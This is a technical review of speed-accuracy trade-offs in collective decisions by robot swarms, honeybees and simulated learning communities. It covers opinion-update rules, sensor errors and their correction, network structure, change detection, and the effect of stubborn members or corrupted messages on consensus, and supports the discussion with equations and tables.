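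Pooling errors make decisions both slower and more accurate because they help minority opinions persist. When a group has nearly agreed on A, the remaining support for B shrinks at a rate of 1 − αQ. With Q = 0.9, this rate falls from 1 under the majority rule to 0.1 under the voter rule, because the last supporters of B still win an occasional convert, which delays the decision. When most of the group favours B, the same errors let a few supporters of A win converts, and their number grows because A is advertised for longer.

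A group using the voter rule can still choose the worse option if it stops deliberating too early. If A starts with 30% support, each member has to update about eight times before A overtakes B, and about 53 times before A reaches 99%. If the group had to choose the more popular option after five updates per member, it would choose B. Giving a majority-rule group the same time to deliberate would not help it correct a bad start.

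In a physical swarm, members may return to the sites between updates and take new readings. A slower swarm then also gathers more evidence, so Reina and colleagues' explanation may be partly right. Their model can't test this, because its members never take a second reading.

### Errors in measuring the options

Faulty sensors affect the decision differently, because they can change which option gets more advertising. Suppose two sites have qualities of 1 and 0.9, but every robot overrates the worse site by 20% and reads it as 1.08. A large swarm that uses the voter rule will then reliably choose the worse site, even if most robots favour the better one at first. A swarm that uses the majority rule still chooses the better site if more than 52% of the robots initially support it. Pooling errors make a group more responsive to advertising, which helps only if the better option gets more of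 it.

Errors that differ from robot to robot and average out to zero may do little harm, as the tests of the weighted voter model showed. But they did more harm in Khaluf's simulations, reported in *Robot Swarms Decide under Perception Errors in Best-of-N Problems*. In one swarm of 210 robots, choosing between two sites with a quality ratio of 0.8, a third of the robots measured accurately, a third overestimated the worse site by the full difference in quality between the sites, and a third underestimated it by the same amount. The swarm chose the better site 67% of the time.

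These robots compared the average readings of the neighbours they happened to meet and passed those averages on as their own readings. An early cluster of overestimates could therefore spread, even though the errors cancelled out across the swarm. When the swarm had no overestimating robots, it always chose correctly, because underestimating the worse site only made the choice easier.

Khaluf's self-classification method, which here gave inaccurate robots half as much weight, raised accuracy from 67% to 77%. It also lengthened the decision from about 4,000 time steps to about 5,500, mostly because the robots spent 1,250 steps comparing readings before each round of discussion. In this case, the extra time brought in useful information. When robots misjudged both sites, the same procedure also slowed the swarm, but accuracy fell from 64% to 60%.

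Differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance in these simulations. For example, without classification, a swarm with 30 overestimating robots was right less often (53%) than a swarm with 70 (67%). Normally, a robot that had interacted with enough others began to count itself as accurate, whatever its readings had shown. When Khaluf removed this rule and ignored inaccurate robots entirely, accuracy in the swarm that misjudged both sites rose from 60% to 100%, a change too large to dismiss. The robots in this case had classified themselves correctly 99% of the time, and a swarm that classified itself less reliably could end up ignoring the wrong members.

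### Correcting for a known sensor error

If robots know how often their sensors are wrong, they can correct for it without singling anyone out. Chin, Khaluf and Pinciroli (2023), in *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors*, simulated robots that moved over black and white tiles and estimated what share of them, f, was black. Each sensor reported the right colour with probability b, so the share of tiles that looked black was

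s = bf + (1 − b)(1 − f).

A robot that knows b can solve this for the true share:

f = (s + b − 1) / (2b − 1).

If 55% of the tiles are black and b is 0.75, the robot sees black 52.5% of the time, and the formula converts this back to 55%. If we treat the two colours as options and their frequencies as qualities, the faulty sensor raises the apparent quality ratio from 0.82 to 0.90, which makes the choice harder, though black still appears more common. To be as sure as it would be with a perfect sensor, the robot needs about four times as many readings, or about 16 times as many if b is 0.625.

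The simulations showed the same pattern. Each robot averaged its estimate with its neighbours', giving more weight to the more certain estimates. Even robots with b = 0.625 made good estimates, although they took longer. Chin and colleagues also had each robot pick one of ten ranges for the share of black tiles, which makes it a best-of-10 problem. When all the sensors in a swarm were equally accurate and correct at least 67.5% of the time, every robot eventually picked the right range. At ten observations per second, this took less than 17 minutes.

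More communication made these swarms faster without making them less accurate. Chin and colleagues attribute this to each robot sharing only the estimate from its own readings, unlike the robots in Aguirre and colleagues' experiment, which passed on mixed estimates.

### When robots misjudge their own sensors

The correction can go wrong if a robot uses the wrong value of b. In *Adaptive Self-Calibration for Minimalistic Collective Perception by Imperfect Robot Swarms*, Chin and Pinciroli (2024) simulated 20 robots, some or all of which started with a wrong value for their sensors' accuracy. Suppose 95% of the tiles are black and a sensor is right 55% of the time, so that 54.5% of the tiles look black. A robot that uses the correct accuracy estimates the share of black tiles at 95%, while one that assumes its sensor is right 95% of the time estimates it at 55%.

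The overconfident robot's estimate is far off, but it settles sooner. The first robot uses the correct accuracy for its poor sensor, so it divides by 2b − 1 = 0.1, which magnifies random fluctuations in its readings tenfold. The overconfident robot divides by 0.9, which hardly magnifies them. It also reports greater certainty, so it has more influence on its neighbours. In the simulations, swarms with more overconfident robots generally reached stable estimates faster and were less accurate.

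This trade-off concerns how close the estimate is to the truth. If the swarm only had to decide which colour was more common, both robots in the example would eventually choose black. As long as the true and assumed accuracies are both above 50%, a mistaken belief about accuracy moves the long-run estimate towards or away from an even split, but never past it. Chin and Pinciroli measured the estimates rather than the choice of colour, so their results don't show that overconfident swarms would pick the wrong colour more often.

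Robots could repair their estimates by comparing them with their neighbours'. If the difference was too large to be plausible, a robot treated its neighbours' average as correct and used it to work out its own sensor's accuracy. When only the miscalibrated robots did this, and did it often, swarms in which up to half the robots were overconfident performed as well as swarms with no miscalibrated robots. Underconfident robots were harder to correct, and the swarm fully recovered only if they made up no more than a tenth of it.

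In practice, operators may not know which robots need correcting. When Chin and Pinciroli let every robot recalibrate, the swarms usually did better than without correction, but the results varied more. Robots that had been right could adjust to neighbours that were wrong. The method also had limits when every robot was miscalibrated, because the swarm had no reliable robot to use as a reference.

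Sensors can also get worse during the task. *BayesCPF* (Chin and Pinciroli, 2025) lets each robot track this decline. The robot repeatedly uses its current belief about the sensor's accuracy to estimate the share of black tiles, then uses that estimate to update the belief. In simulations with 15 robots, this worked nearly as well as knowing the sensor's true accuracy, provided the robots started with the right value. Starting with the wrong value did more harm than misjudging how fast the sensor was deteriorating. The method was also effective on six physical robots, although Chin and Pinciroli simulated the sensor errors by flipping some readings in software.

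A sensor that is right only half the time reports black for half the tiles, whatever the floor looks like. Once the simulated sensors had declined that far, the estimates swung wildly and further readings could not improve them. When the decline stopped at 70% accuracy, the estimates remained much more accurate. Early readings are the most valuable for a swarm with failing sensors, so each robot gave more weight to older estimates when it recalibrated its sensor.

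## When does limited communication improve a collective decision?

Limiting communication can improve a collective decision when it stops an early mistake or an outdated choice from taking over the group, giving a better-informed minority time to win support. But the same limits slow the spread of good evidence, and some groups become both faster and more accurate when their members have more links. The effect of limiting communication depends largely on whether members pass on opinions or observations, and on whether they keep gathering their own evidence.

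### Fixed options on a network

Reina and colleagues extended their pooling-error model to networks in which each member hears only its neighbours. They assumed that members with the same number of neighbours behave alike, so the model needs one equation for each number of neighbours instead of one for each member.

Well-connected members have more influence in such a network. Suppose half the members have two links and half have ten. A random link from any member leads to a well-connected one 83% of the time (10/12), so members hear the opinions of the well-connected half five times as often as those of the other half.

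Let h be the chance that a random link leads to a supporter of A, the better option. If i of a member's k neighbours support A, they send a share i/(i + Q(k − i)) of the messages it hears, where Q is the quality ratio. The support for A among members with k neighbours, aₖ, then changes at the rate

daₖ/dt = Σ C(k, i) hⁱ (1 − h)^(k − i) P_α(i / (i + Q(k − i))) − aₖ, for i from 0 to k,

where P_α is the chance of adopting an opinion, given its share of the messages and the pooling error α.

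Reina and colleagues first applied this to scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links and many members have very few. The share of members with k links is proportional to 1/k^γ, so a higher exponent γ means fewer hubs. They tried exponents of 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1, with a minimum of 1, 2 or 3 links per member. As before, they simulated groups of 500 with a random level of initial support for A.

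When the minimum was 1 or 2, networks with a higher exponent chose A over a wider range of conditions but took slightly longer to agree. Accuracy rose more in the simulations than the equations predicted. When the minimum was 3, the exponent made almost no difference in the equations and only a small one in the simulations.

The equation suggests why one extra link matters so much. Suppose a member makes no pooling errors (α = 0) and has two neighbours. If they support different options, the A-supporter sends more messages and the member adopts A, so it adopts B only if both neighbours support B. With three neighbours, a tie is impossible, and at Q = 0.9 two B-supporters always send more messages than one A-supporter, so A's advantage in advertising never changes the result.

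The table gives the initial support that A needs if every member has the same number of neighbours and those neighbours' opinions reflect those of the whole group. The values come from the equation with α = 0 and Q = 0.9.

| Neighbours | Initial support A needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | Any |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 6 | 35% |
| 20 | 47% |
| Everyone | 47% |

When every member has at least two links, the share with exactly two rises from about 44% to 64% as the exponent goes from 2.2 to 3.1. More members can then have neighbours who are evenly split, and A wins those ties. When the minimum is three, most of the poorly connected members have three neighbours, so they cannot have a tie.

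This advantage depends on how members break ties. In the experiment with 100 Kilobots, robots kept their opinions after a tie, so reducing the number of links in that swarm might not produce the same gain.

Reina and colleagues also simulated 200 members linked at random, with about 4 links each in one case and 40 in the other. The number of links had no visible effect on the outcome, so their general conclusion that lower connectivity improves accuracy doesn't hold for every kind of network.

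### Why rings were both fast and accurate

On a ring, each member is linked to its nearest neighbours on either side. Reina and colleagues tested rings of 500 members with 4, 6 or 20 neighbours each. Rings with few neighbours per member were more accurate and also decided quickly, so there was no trade-off between speed and accuracy. The equations predicted these results poorly, especially for rings with 4 neighbours per member, which chose A under many conditions where mistakes were possible according to the equations.

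The equations assume that a member's neighbours are a random sample of the group, but neighbours on a ring influence each other and form clusters with the same opinion. Suppose that each member has four neighbours, two on each side, and that α is 0 and Q is 0.9. If three A-supporters stand in a row, the B-supporter next to them has two neighbours who support A and two who support B. It switches to A because A's supporters send more messages. Each of the three A-supporters also has at least two neighbours who support A, so it keeps its opinion. The cluster can therefore only grow, and it eventually takes over the ring.

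If 100 of the 500 members support A at first and are placed at random around the ring, the chance that at least three of them are side by side somewhere is about 96%. In a fully connected group, the same 100 would lose, because A needs 47% support to win. Sparse rings can also decide quickly, because small clusters of A-supporters form in many places and each has only a short gap to fill.

To test whether clustering caused the high accuracy, Reina and colleagues took a ring with six neighbours per member and swapped the ends of some links. Each member still had six neighbours, but some were now far away on the ring. As more links were swapped, the results moved closer to the equations' predictions. The high accuracy therefore came from the arrangement of the links rather than their number.

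Clusters cannot help if members take too little notice of their neighbours. On a ring where each member had two neighbours, with Q = 0.9 and α = 1.5, the equations predicted agreement on A, but most simulated groups were still split after 500,000 steps. A lone B-supporter in such a ring is almost as likely to gain a convert as to switch to A (the ratio is 0.99), so the group can come close to agreement many times without reaching it.

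### When a better option appears

A group that has agreed on the best option may have to switch when a better one appears. When a few members discover the new option, nearly all the others still favour the old one. Talamali, Saha and colleagues studied this problem in *When less is more* (2021), using 50 Kilobots in an arena one metre square.

An overhead system gave each robot its position and a noisy reading of any site within 20 centimetres. The robots did not know how many sites there were or where to find them. They wandered and broadcast the location of the site they supported, more often if they rated it highly. A robot that heard a conflicting opinion first became undecided, then headed for a site that its neighbours supported. It had to reach that site and take its own reading before advertising it.

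Talamali and colleagues started a robot swarm in full agreement on a blue site of quality 0.6, then introduced a red site of quality 0.8. Robots that found the red site could compare it with the blue one and switch. Six runs used a communication range of about 10 centimetres, and six used a virtual link that let every robot hear the whole swarm. They counted a run as successful if average support for red exceeded 80% in the last ten minutes.

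Every swarm with short-range communication switched to the red site, but swarms with global communication did not switch reliably. In the short-range runs, the researchers then removed the red site and later swapped the qualities of the blue site and a green one. The swarms adapted to both changes.

Simulations showed the same effect over a wider range of conditions. When a site of quality 0.8 appeared after the swarm had settled on one of quality 0.7, fully connected swarms of more than ten robots never switched. At very short communication ranges, robots seldom met, so news of the better site spread slowly. Swarms adapted fastest at an intermediate range.

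### How a majority drowns out a discovery

A robot that discovers the red site can recruit others, but the recruits have to travel there before they can advertise it. Suppose the trip takes a minute and a recruit checks its messages every two seconds. In a fully connected swarm, it has about 30 opportunities to hear a message for blue and turn back. If it meets another robot only once a minute on average, it has a 37% chance of meeting nobody on the way. The 100 Kilobots in the earlier experiment did not turn back on the way, because they could change their opinions only when leaving the nest.

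Talamali and colleagues built this disadvantage into their equations by limiting how many recruits each robot can win. Let M be the average number of robots that come within communication range of a robot per unit of time. M rises with the size of the swarm and with the square of the range, so doubling the range quadruples it. If s is the share of the swarm that supports the other site, a robot advertising a site of quality q gains recruits at a rate proportional to

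q × Ms / (1 + Ms).

Adding recruiting robots raises the recruitment rate when M is small, but the rate levels off when M is large because each listener acts on only one message at a time and most messages compete with one another.

We can use this to find how much support the new site needs. Let a be the share of the swarm that supports it, and let Q be the old site's quality divided by the new one's. In the simplest version of the model, where robots switch directly from one site to the other, and leaving out new discoveries, the new site gains support if

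a > (Q(1 + M) − 1) / (M(1 + Q)).

With Q at 0.75, as in the Kilobot experiment, the new site can spread from any level of support if M is below a third. It needs 14% support when M is 0.5, 29% when M is 1 and 40% when M is 5. As M increases further, the requirement approaches Q/(1 + Q), or 43%, the same share the better option needs under the majority rule in a fully connected group. Robots that keep discovering the site can maintain a small share of support, but they are unlikely to make up 40% of the swarm when the other robots keep winning them back.

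The same formula helps explain why swarms with a good site need a larger improvement before they move, as Talamali and colleagues also found. An increase in quality from 0.5 to 0.6 gives Q = 0.83, while one from 0.8 to 0.9 gives Q = 0.89. The second discovery needs more support for any given M, although the improvement is the same size. This may be useful if moving takes a lot of time or energy, because a swarm with a good site has less to gain from another move.

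News still spread fastest in a fully connected swarm when robots only had to pass it on, without weighing it against other opinions. Robots with error-free sensors performed well without communicating at all, because each could identify the best site by itself.

### How quickly recruits should speak up

Talamali and colleagues could not easily vary the delay before recruits began to advertise, because it depended on travel and traffic. Aust, Talamali and colleagues (2022) removed the travel in *The Hidden Benefits of Limited Communication and Slow Sensing in Collective Monitoring* by simulating 50 Kilobots that had to agree on the more common colour on a floor of blue and yellow tiles. Every robot started out committed to blue, as if yellow had just become more common.

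After being recruited, a robot sampled the floor and broadcast more often as it collected readings. It took 15 readings, four seconds apart, so it needed a minute to reach its full broadcasting rate. Under these conditions, a longer communication range made the swarm less likely to switch to yellow. When sampling was quick, a long range was no longer a disadvantage, because a recruited robot could recruit others before the majority converted it back.

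A designer with a well-connected swarm could therefore shorten the delay instead of reducing the range. But in a sparsely connected swarm, quick sampling made adaptation less likely. Aust and colleagues counted only swarms that adapted within 40 minutes, so robots that spent longer on their own readings helped the group adapt in time.

Slower sampling gives better estimates, partly because a moving robot's readings then come from more widely spaced tiles. To separate this benefit from the effect of the delay, Aust and colleagues gave robots estimates with a fixed amount of error, however long they sampled. Sparse swarms adapted at any sampling speed when the estimates had no error, but only with slow sampling when the errors were large. Better estimates therefore cannot fully explain why slow sampling helped. Aust and colleagues could not explain the rest of the effect mathematically because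 their equations left out noise.

### Detecting that the options have changed

Robots can also escape an outdated decision by detecting that the environment has changed and discarding old evidence. In *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments*, Siemensma, Travassos and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that judged whether a floor had more black or white tiles. Halfway through each 20-minute run, the two colours swapped proportions, for example from 70% white to 30% white.

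Each robot counted its own readings together with those it received from neighbours. It also kept two running totals, one for an unexpected excess of white tiles and one for an unexpected excess of black. After every reading, the total for black changed by

expected share of white − reading − δ,

where the reading is 1 for white and 0 for black, and δ is a small allowance for chance. If the total fell below zero, the robot reset it to zero. If it passed a threshold, the robot discarded its counts and started again.

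Suppose a robot's estimate is 70% white tiles, but the true share has dropped to 30%. With δ = 0.05, the total for black rises by 0.35 per reading on average, so it takes about 29 readings to pass a threshold of 10. If the share drops only from 55% to 45%, the total rises by 0.05 per reading on average and takes about 200 readings. In practice it takes longer, because the robot's estimate gradually shifts towards the new share as it counts more tiles. A lower threshold would detect changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

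Siemensma and colleagues compared this method with Pfister and Hamann's 2023 method, in which each robot searched its full history for a change and also started again if enough of its neighbours did. The table shows how long each method took to detect a change and what share of its alarms were correct.

| Method | Drop in white tiles | Delay, all robots linked | Delay, short range | Correct alarms, all linked | Correct alarms, short range |
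|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running totals | 70% to 30% | 20 s | 62 s | 65% | 56% |
| Running totals | 55% to 45% | 131 s | 214 s | 52% | 48% |
| Full history and neighbours' resets | 70% to 30% | 21 s | 81 s | 20% | 97% |
| Full history and neighbours' resets | 55% to 45% | 93 s | 199 s | 13% | 57% |

With running totals, more communication made detection faster and slightly more reliable. Robots shared individual readings, so each link brought in new evidence about the current state of the floor. With the earlier method, more links also sped up detection, but most alarms were false. Robots using that method passed on resets as well as readings, and one robot's false alarm could help set off others.

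The swarms differed in more than communication range, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of communication. The fully linked swarms had five robots and the short-range swarms had eight. Under the earlier method, two resetting neighbours were enough to make a robot start again in the fully linked swarms, while three were needed in the short-range swarms. The two methods can still be compared within each swarm, because every robot ran both on the same readings.

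The running totals are ten numbers, which take only 40 bytes to store. In the original study, the full history of 600 readings took 82 kilobytes, but a Kilobot, the robot used in many of these experiments, has only 32 kilobytes available. A method that depends on the full history would therefore be impractical on Kilobots.

A change in the pattern of tiles can also cause false alarms. If tiles of the same colour are clumped, a robot that crosses a large black patch may conclude that the whole floor has changed. Siemensma and colleagues had robots check how often successive readings differed. On a floor with 56% white tiles, independent readings should differ about 49% of the time. When they differed less often, the robot took longer steps between readings. This gave it fewer readings per minute but reduced false alarms and improved accuracy.

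### Letting part of the swarm decide

A swarm can also limit communication by involving fewer robots in the decision. In *SubCDM*, Fuady, Tarapore and Soorati (2025) simulated 100 robots that used the weighted voter model to choose the more common of two floor colours. Only some of the robots took part, and the swarm added more when those robots could not agree.

In one version, a leader first formed a group from the robots in direct contact with it. If the group failed to reach a stable majority of 80% within 150 seconds, the leader added robots one link further away. In the other version, each robot joined at random, with a probability that rose if it kept receiving conflicting opinions. Robots that did not take part relayed messages.

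Both versions were about as accurate as the full swarm over quality ratios from 0.52 to 0.92, but they took longer. Easy choices needed fewer robots, which left the others free for other work. Part of the delay came from searching for a large enough group, and the leader also waited for two decisions in a row to match. The comparison therefore doesn't show how fast a small group would be if it started at the right size.

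When Fuady and colleagues reduced how often robots could exchange messages, decisions became slower in both the random version and the version with a leader. The random version compensated by adding robots. The version with a leader lost robots because they dropped out of contact, and its decisions became worse. In this study, using fewer robots saved effort but did not improve accuracy.

### Groups that learn by trying options

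Philosophers and organisation researchers have asked whether fewer links also help communities of people who learn from one another. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman simulated researchers choosing between an option with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. Each researcher tried whichever option seemed better, then used Bayes' rule to update its beliefs from its own results and its neighbours'.

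Communities in which every researcher saw everyone's results learned fastest, but those in which each researcher saw only two others' results were more likely to settle on the better option. A researcher who loses confidence in the new option stops testing it. If everyone sees the same unlucky results, everyone may stop at once, and nobody will produce the evidence that could correct the mistake. With fewer links, some researchers never see those results and keep testing.

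David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar pattern in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Their simulated agents searched for good solutions to a complex problem, where an agent could reach a solution that no small change would improve, even though better ones existed. Each agent copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change to its own solution. Well-connected groups did better at first, but poorly connected groups found better solutions in the long run because their members did not all copy the same early success.

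Zollman's result holds only when learning is difficult. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the settings of his model in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Fewer links helped in only a small part of the range they explored, where the options were very similar, each trial gave little evidence and the community was small. Elsewhere, fully connected communities were about as reliable as those with fewer links, and they learned faster.

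Limiting communication can keep misleading results from spreading, but this helps little when the options differ enough that such results are rare. Suppose the familiar treatment works in 50% of cases and the new one in 50.1%. A trial of 1,000 patients will then give fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time, making the new treatment look worse. If the new treatment works in 55% of cases, this happens less than once in a thousand trials.

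An experiment with people contradicted Lazer and Friedman's result. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a map for oil over 15 rounds. Each player saw where three others had drilled and how much they had earned. Groups did better when information could reach everyone in fewer steps, even though they had searched a map designed so that early success could lead players away from the best location.

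Every player in that experiment had three neighbours, so it tested the arrangement of links, not their number. The result still counts against Lazer and Friedman's explanation, which also predicts that slower spread of information should help on such a map. One likely reason for the difference is that the simulated agents copied by a fixed rule, while people explored more or less depending on what they saw. Players who keep exploring after a neighbour's success are less likely to get stuck and can use good information as soon as it arrives.

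Fewer links therefore help most when a mistaken belief stops members from gathering the evidence that would correct it. The researchers in Zollman's model stop testing an option they think is worse, and a Kilobot that turns back never takes a reading of the new site. Fewer links protect such a group only if some members keep sampling for themselves. Those members are also the most likely to notice when options change. The robots in Siemensma and colleagues' simulations sampled the floor whatever they believed, so they could share readings widely and still gather new evidence.

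A group can change its number of links during a decision. Talamali and colleagues suggest that a robot could shorten its communication range when it has fresh information of its own and lengthen it when that information is old. Such a swarm might agree quickly and still notice a better site, but they did not test the idea.

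## How do inhibition, stubborn members and corrupted messages change the trade-off?

Inhibition here means a signal that makes a committed member undecided. It lets a group agree quickly even when some members are stubborn or some messages are false, but it can also keep the group on a wrong choice. By contrast, a group using the voter rule rarely gets stuck on the worse option, but a little interference can stop it from deciding at all.

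### The honeybee stop signal

A honeybee that has been attacked at a food source can discourage nestmates from advertising it by butting her head against a dancing bee and vibrating for a fraction of a second. *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (Seeley et al., 2011) showed that scouts use the same signal when a swarm is choosing a nest.

They first filmed 40 dancing scouts at close range. Of these, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals, and they stopped dancing about 36 seconds after the first one. A single signal rarely had an immediate effect. In another 109 dances, most signals came near the end. Long dances had not attracted many signals by the halfway point, as they should have if signals and endings had both just become more likely as a dance went on. This is good evidence that the signals cause dances to end, although the researchers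 never delivered a signal themselves.

To learn who signals to whom, Seeley et al. gave two swarms a choice of two identical nest boxes and marked visitors to one box pink and visitors to the other yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 signals from scouts of the other box and only 24 from scouts of their own. After the choice, when scouts began piping to prepare the swarm for flight, dancers received 185 signals from scouts of the other box and 210 from scouts of their own. The scouts were by then stopping dances for both boxes, which helps gather all the dancers for the flight.

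In Seeley et al.'s models, a swarm with two equally good sites stays divided if scouts send stop signals to every dancer they meet, but settles on one site at random if they send enough signals and aim them at dancers advertising the other site. The boxes in the experiment were identical, so it could not test whether stop signals make a choice more or less accurate.

### What an undecided state does

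The robot version of this rule is cross-inhibition. A committed robot that hears a conflicting opinion becomes undecided, and an undecided robot adopts the next opinion it hears. Andreagiovanni Reina, who led much of this research, calls this undecided state "a moment of indecision" in AlphaGalileo's *Bee-inspired algorithm helps robot swarms reach consensus*.

Let a, b and u be the shares of the group that support A, support B and are undecided. As before, A is the better option and Q is the quality ratio. Supporters of A send messages at a rate of 1 and supporters of B at a rate of Q. Under the voter rule, nobody is undecided, and

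da/dt = (1 − Q)ab.

Under cross-inhibition,

da/dt = a(u − Qb)

db/dt = b(Qu − a).

In the first equation, au is the rate at which A's supporters recruit undecided members, and Qab is the rate at which B's supporters make A's supporters undecided. The second equation has the corresponding terms for B.

Suppose the options are equally good, so that Q = 1. Under the voter rule, da/dt is zero at every split, and only chance can bring the group to agreement. Under cross-inhibition, subtracting one equation from the other gives

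d(a − b)/dt = u(a − b).

The larger side silences more of its opponents and also recruits more of the members that either side has silenced. Any lead therefore grows, and it grows faster when more members are undecided. In an evenly divided group, about a third of the members soon become undecided, and a lead then doubles roughly every two time units. One unit is the average wait for a message when everyone else supports A.

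The same process can lock in a mistake. A supporter of B changes sides only after hearing two messages for A in a row. The first makes it undecided, and the second makes it a supporter of A. This rarely happens when nearly everyone supports B. The majority rule creates the same problem.

If nobody is undecided at the start, solving the equations shows that A needs about 23% of the group to win when Q = 0.5, and about 46% when Q = 0.9. Under the voter rule, any support is enough in a very large group.

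In *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022) measured how long simulated groups took to recover from full agreement on the worse option. Groups using the voter rule recovered quickly, but those using cross-inhibition seldom recovered in a reasonable time unless the options were very different or the group contained many stubborn members.

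### One number for three kinds of interference

So far, every message has reflected what some ordinary member believes. In a 2026 *Nature Communications* study of biased robot swarms, Zakir and colleagues examined cases where some messages do not. They considered stubborn robots that broadcast but never listen, robots that sometimes check the environment for themselves, and attackers or faults that alter messages.

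Their equations treat all of these as asocial updates, changes of opinion that do not come from a representative sample of peers. Let η be the share of updates that are asocial, and η_A and η_B the shares of those asocial updates that favour A and B. If 10 robots in a swarm of 100 are stubborn, three for A and seven for B, then η is 10% and η_A is 30%. The same values describe a swarm in which an attacker rewrites a tenth of the messages and makes 70% of those favour B. They also describe robots that, one time in ten, ignore their neighbours and adopt the colour of the floor beneath them, if 70% of the floor has B's colour.

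The voter rule becomes

da/dt = (1 − η)(1 − Q)ab + η(η_A b − η_B a),

and cross-inhibition becomes

da/dt = (1 − η)a(u − Qb) + η(η_A u − η_B a)

db/dt = (1 − η)b(Qu − a) + η(η_B u − η_A b).

The equivalence holds for averages in a large, well-mixed group. Zakir and colleagues warn that differences may appear in small groups or when members meet only those nearby. For example, ten stubborn robots in one corner could affect their neighbours far more than ten spread around the arena.

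With equally good options and asocial updates that favour neither, the equations show why the two rules respond so differently. Under the voter rule, a lead changes at a rate of −η times its size, so it shrinks whenever there is any asocial updating. Under cross-inhibition, the rate is

(1 − η)u − η/2

times the lead. At an even split u is one third, so the lead grows as long as η is below 40%. Reina and colleagues found the same limit for stubborn members: in a large group, cross-inhibition could reach agreement until they made up 40% of the whole.

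The limit drops to about 17%, according to Zakir and colleagues, if a member that receives asocial information switches sides at once instead of becoming undecided. This is because each switch reduces the lead by two members rather than one.

The next table shows where a very large group settles when Q = 0.9 and asocial updates favour neither option. The values come from solving the equations above.

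| Asocial share η | Voter rule: support for A | Cross-inhibition: support for A if A wins | Cross-inhibition: support for B if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 80% | 97% | 97% |
| 10% | 69% | 94% | 93% |
| 20% | 60% | 86% | 83% |
| 30% | 56% | 74% | 64% |
| 35% | 55% | 65% | B cannot win |

When a tenth of updates are asocial, the voter rule leaves almost a third of the group supporting the worse option indefinitely. Cross-inhibition gets 94% of the group to agree, but they may agree on the worse option.

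### What the robots did

Reina and colleagues tested the effect of stubborn members on 100 Kilobots choosing between two equally good options. Each run lasted an hour and started from an even split. With 20 stubborn robots, ten on each side, the swarm using the voter rule never agreed, while the swarm using cross-inhibition quickly chose an option and kept it. Four stubborn robots were enough to leave the voter swarm undecided for most of an hour. With 30 stubborn robots, the cross-inhibition swarm often reached a large majority but switched options more than once. It switched even though 30% is below the theoretical limit of 40%, because chance can push a group of 100 from one agreement to the other.

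Zakir and colleagues then studied options of different quality. They simulated 100 robots on a floor of red and blue tiles. In one task, the robots had to find the more common colour, so a robot that checked the floor for itself was more likely to adopt the right answer. In the other, each colour had a quality that didn't depend on how common it was, so the researchers could make the better option rarer. Robots then found the worse option more easily, as a swarm would if the best site were hidden or far away.

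Zakir and colleagues also ran 24 trials with 50 physical Kilobots in an arena one metre square. They tested both rules with quality ratios of 0.66 and 0.92, and with asocial updates that either favoured neither option or favoured the worse one 70% of the time. A robot that checked the floor switched directly to the colour it found, which is the harder version for cross-inhibition. A trial ended when 70% of the robots had supported one option for a minute, or after 20 minutes.

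The results from the physical robots broadly matched the equations and simulations. The swarms fell slightly short of the predictions near full agreement, probably because some robots got stuck at the walls. Three trials per condition are too few to measure accuracy, so the physical experiments mainly confirm that the models describe the right behaviour. The detailed comparison of the two rules relies on simulation.

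In the simulations, the voter rule produced a stable majority for the better colour only when at most about 5% of updates were asocial with Q = 0.92, or 10% with Q = 0.82. With Q = 0.92 and 5% of updates asocial, the voter swarm split evenly when those updates were biased, with about three quarters favouring the worse option. Cross-inhibition always produced a clear majority under the same conditions, though sometimes for the worse option.

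Cross-inhibition was also faster in most conditions, both at reaching any decision and at reaching the right one. Its advantage was greatest when asocial updates favoured the worse option. The average times probably understate the gap, because they exclude undecided runs, which were more common under the voter rule.

### When accuracy comes from a brief fluctuation

The voter rule was sometimes more accurate. Some of that advantage is real, because without asocial updates the voter rule can recover from a bad start that would trap cross-inhibition. With asocial updates, however, Zakir and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to temporary swings past the 75% threshold, which counted as correct decisions.

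In the table above, a voter swarm with Q = 0.9 and η = 10% hovers around 69% support for A. In a swarm of 100, chance typically moves this figure up or down by about 12 percentage points. Six more supporters are enough to bring A to 75%, but B can reach 75% only if A loses 44. Given enough time, nearly every such run will count as a correct decision, although the swarm never settles.

This apparent accuracy would disappear in a larger swarm. In a swarm of 10,000, chance moves support by only about one percentage point, so support would almost never reach 75%. Requiring the majority to last for a minute, as the trials with physical robots did, also rules out the briefest fluctuations.

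This helps explain why, in a study by Zakir and colleagues, the voter rule became slower as swarms grew, while decision time under cross-inhibition stayed nearly constant from 50 to 250 robots. Cross-inhibition turns a small lead into a large one in a swarm of any size. When the options are similar, a voter swarm relies much more on chance, which has less effect in a larger group.

Larger swarms were also more accurate under cross-inhibition. An evenly split swarm starts on the better option's side of the balance point, and a larger swarm is less likely to stray across it. Adding robots therefore improves accuracy almost without slowing the decision. However, the simulations left out crowding, and real robots get in each other's way.

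### How interference can prevent a wrong decision

Once asocial updating passes a certain level, the group can no longer settle on the worse option, so cross-inhibition becomes more accurate (see the end of the table's last column).

When a group has almost agreed on B and there are no asocial updates, any remaining supporters of A receive so many messages for B that they soon stop advertising. Asocial updates keep making some of B's supporters undecided and some undecided members join A. These new supporters of A recruit others, and each advertises more than a supporter of B because A is better. If there are enough of them, B loses supporters faster than it gains them at every level of support, and the group moves to A.

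Zakir and colleagues point out that the extra noise eliminates the wrong consensus even in equations that contain no random events, so it does more than randomly push the group out of a bad decision. This matters because random pushes could also move a group out of a good decision.

Solving the equations for asocial updates that favour neither option shows how much interference is needed and how much agreement is left.

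| Quality ratio Q | Asocial share that removes the wrong consensus | Support for A at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 93% |
| 0.82 | 27% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 71% |

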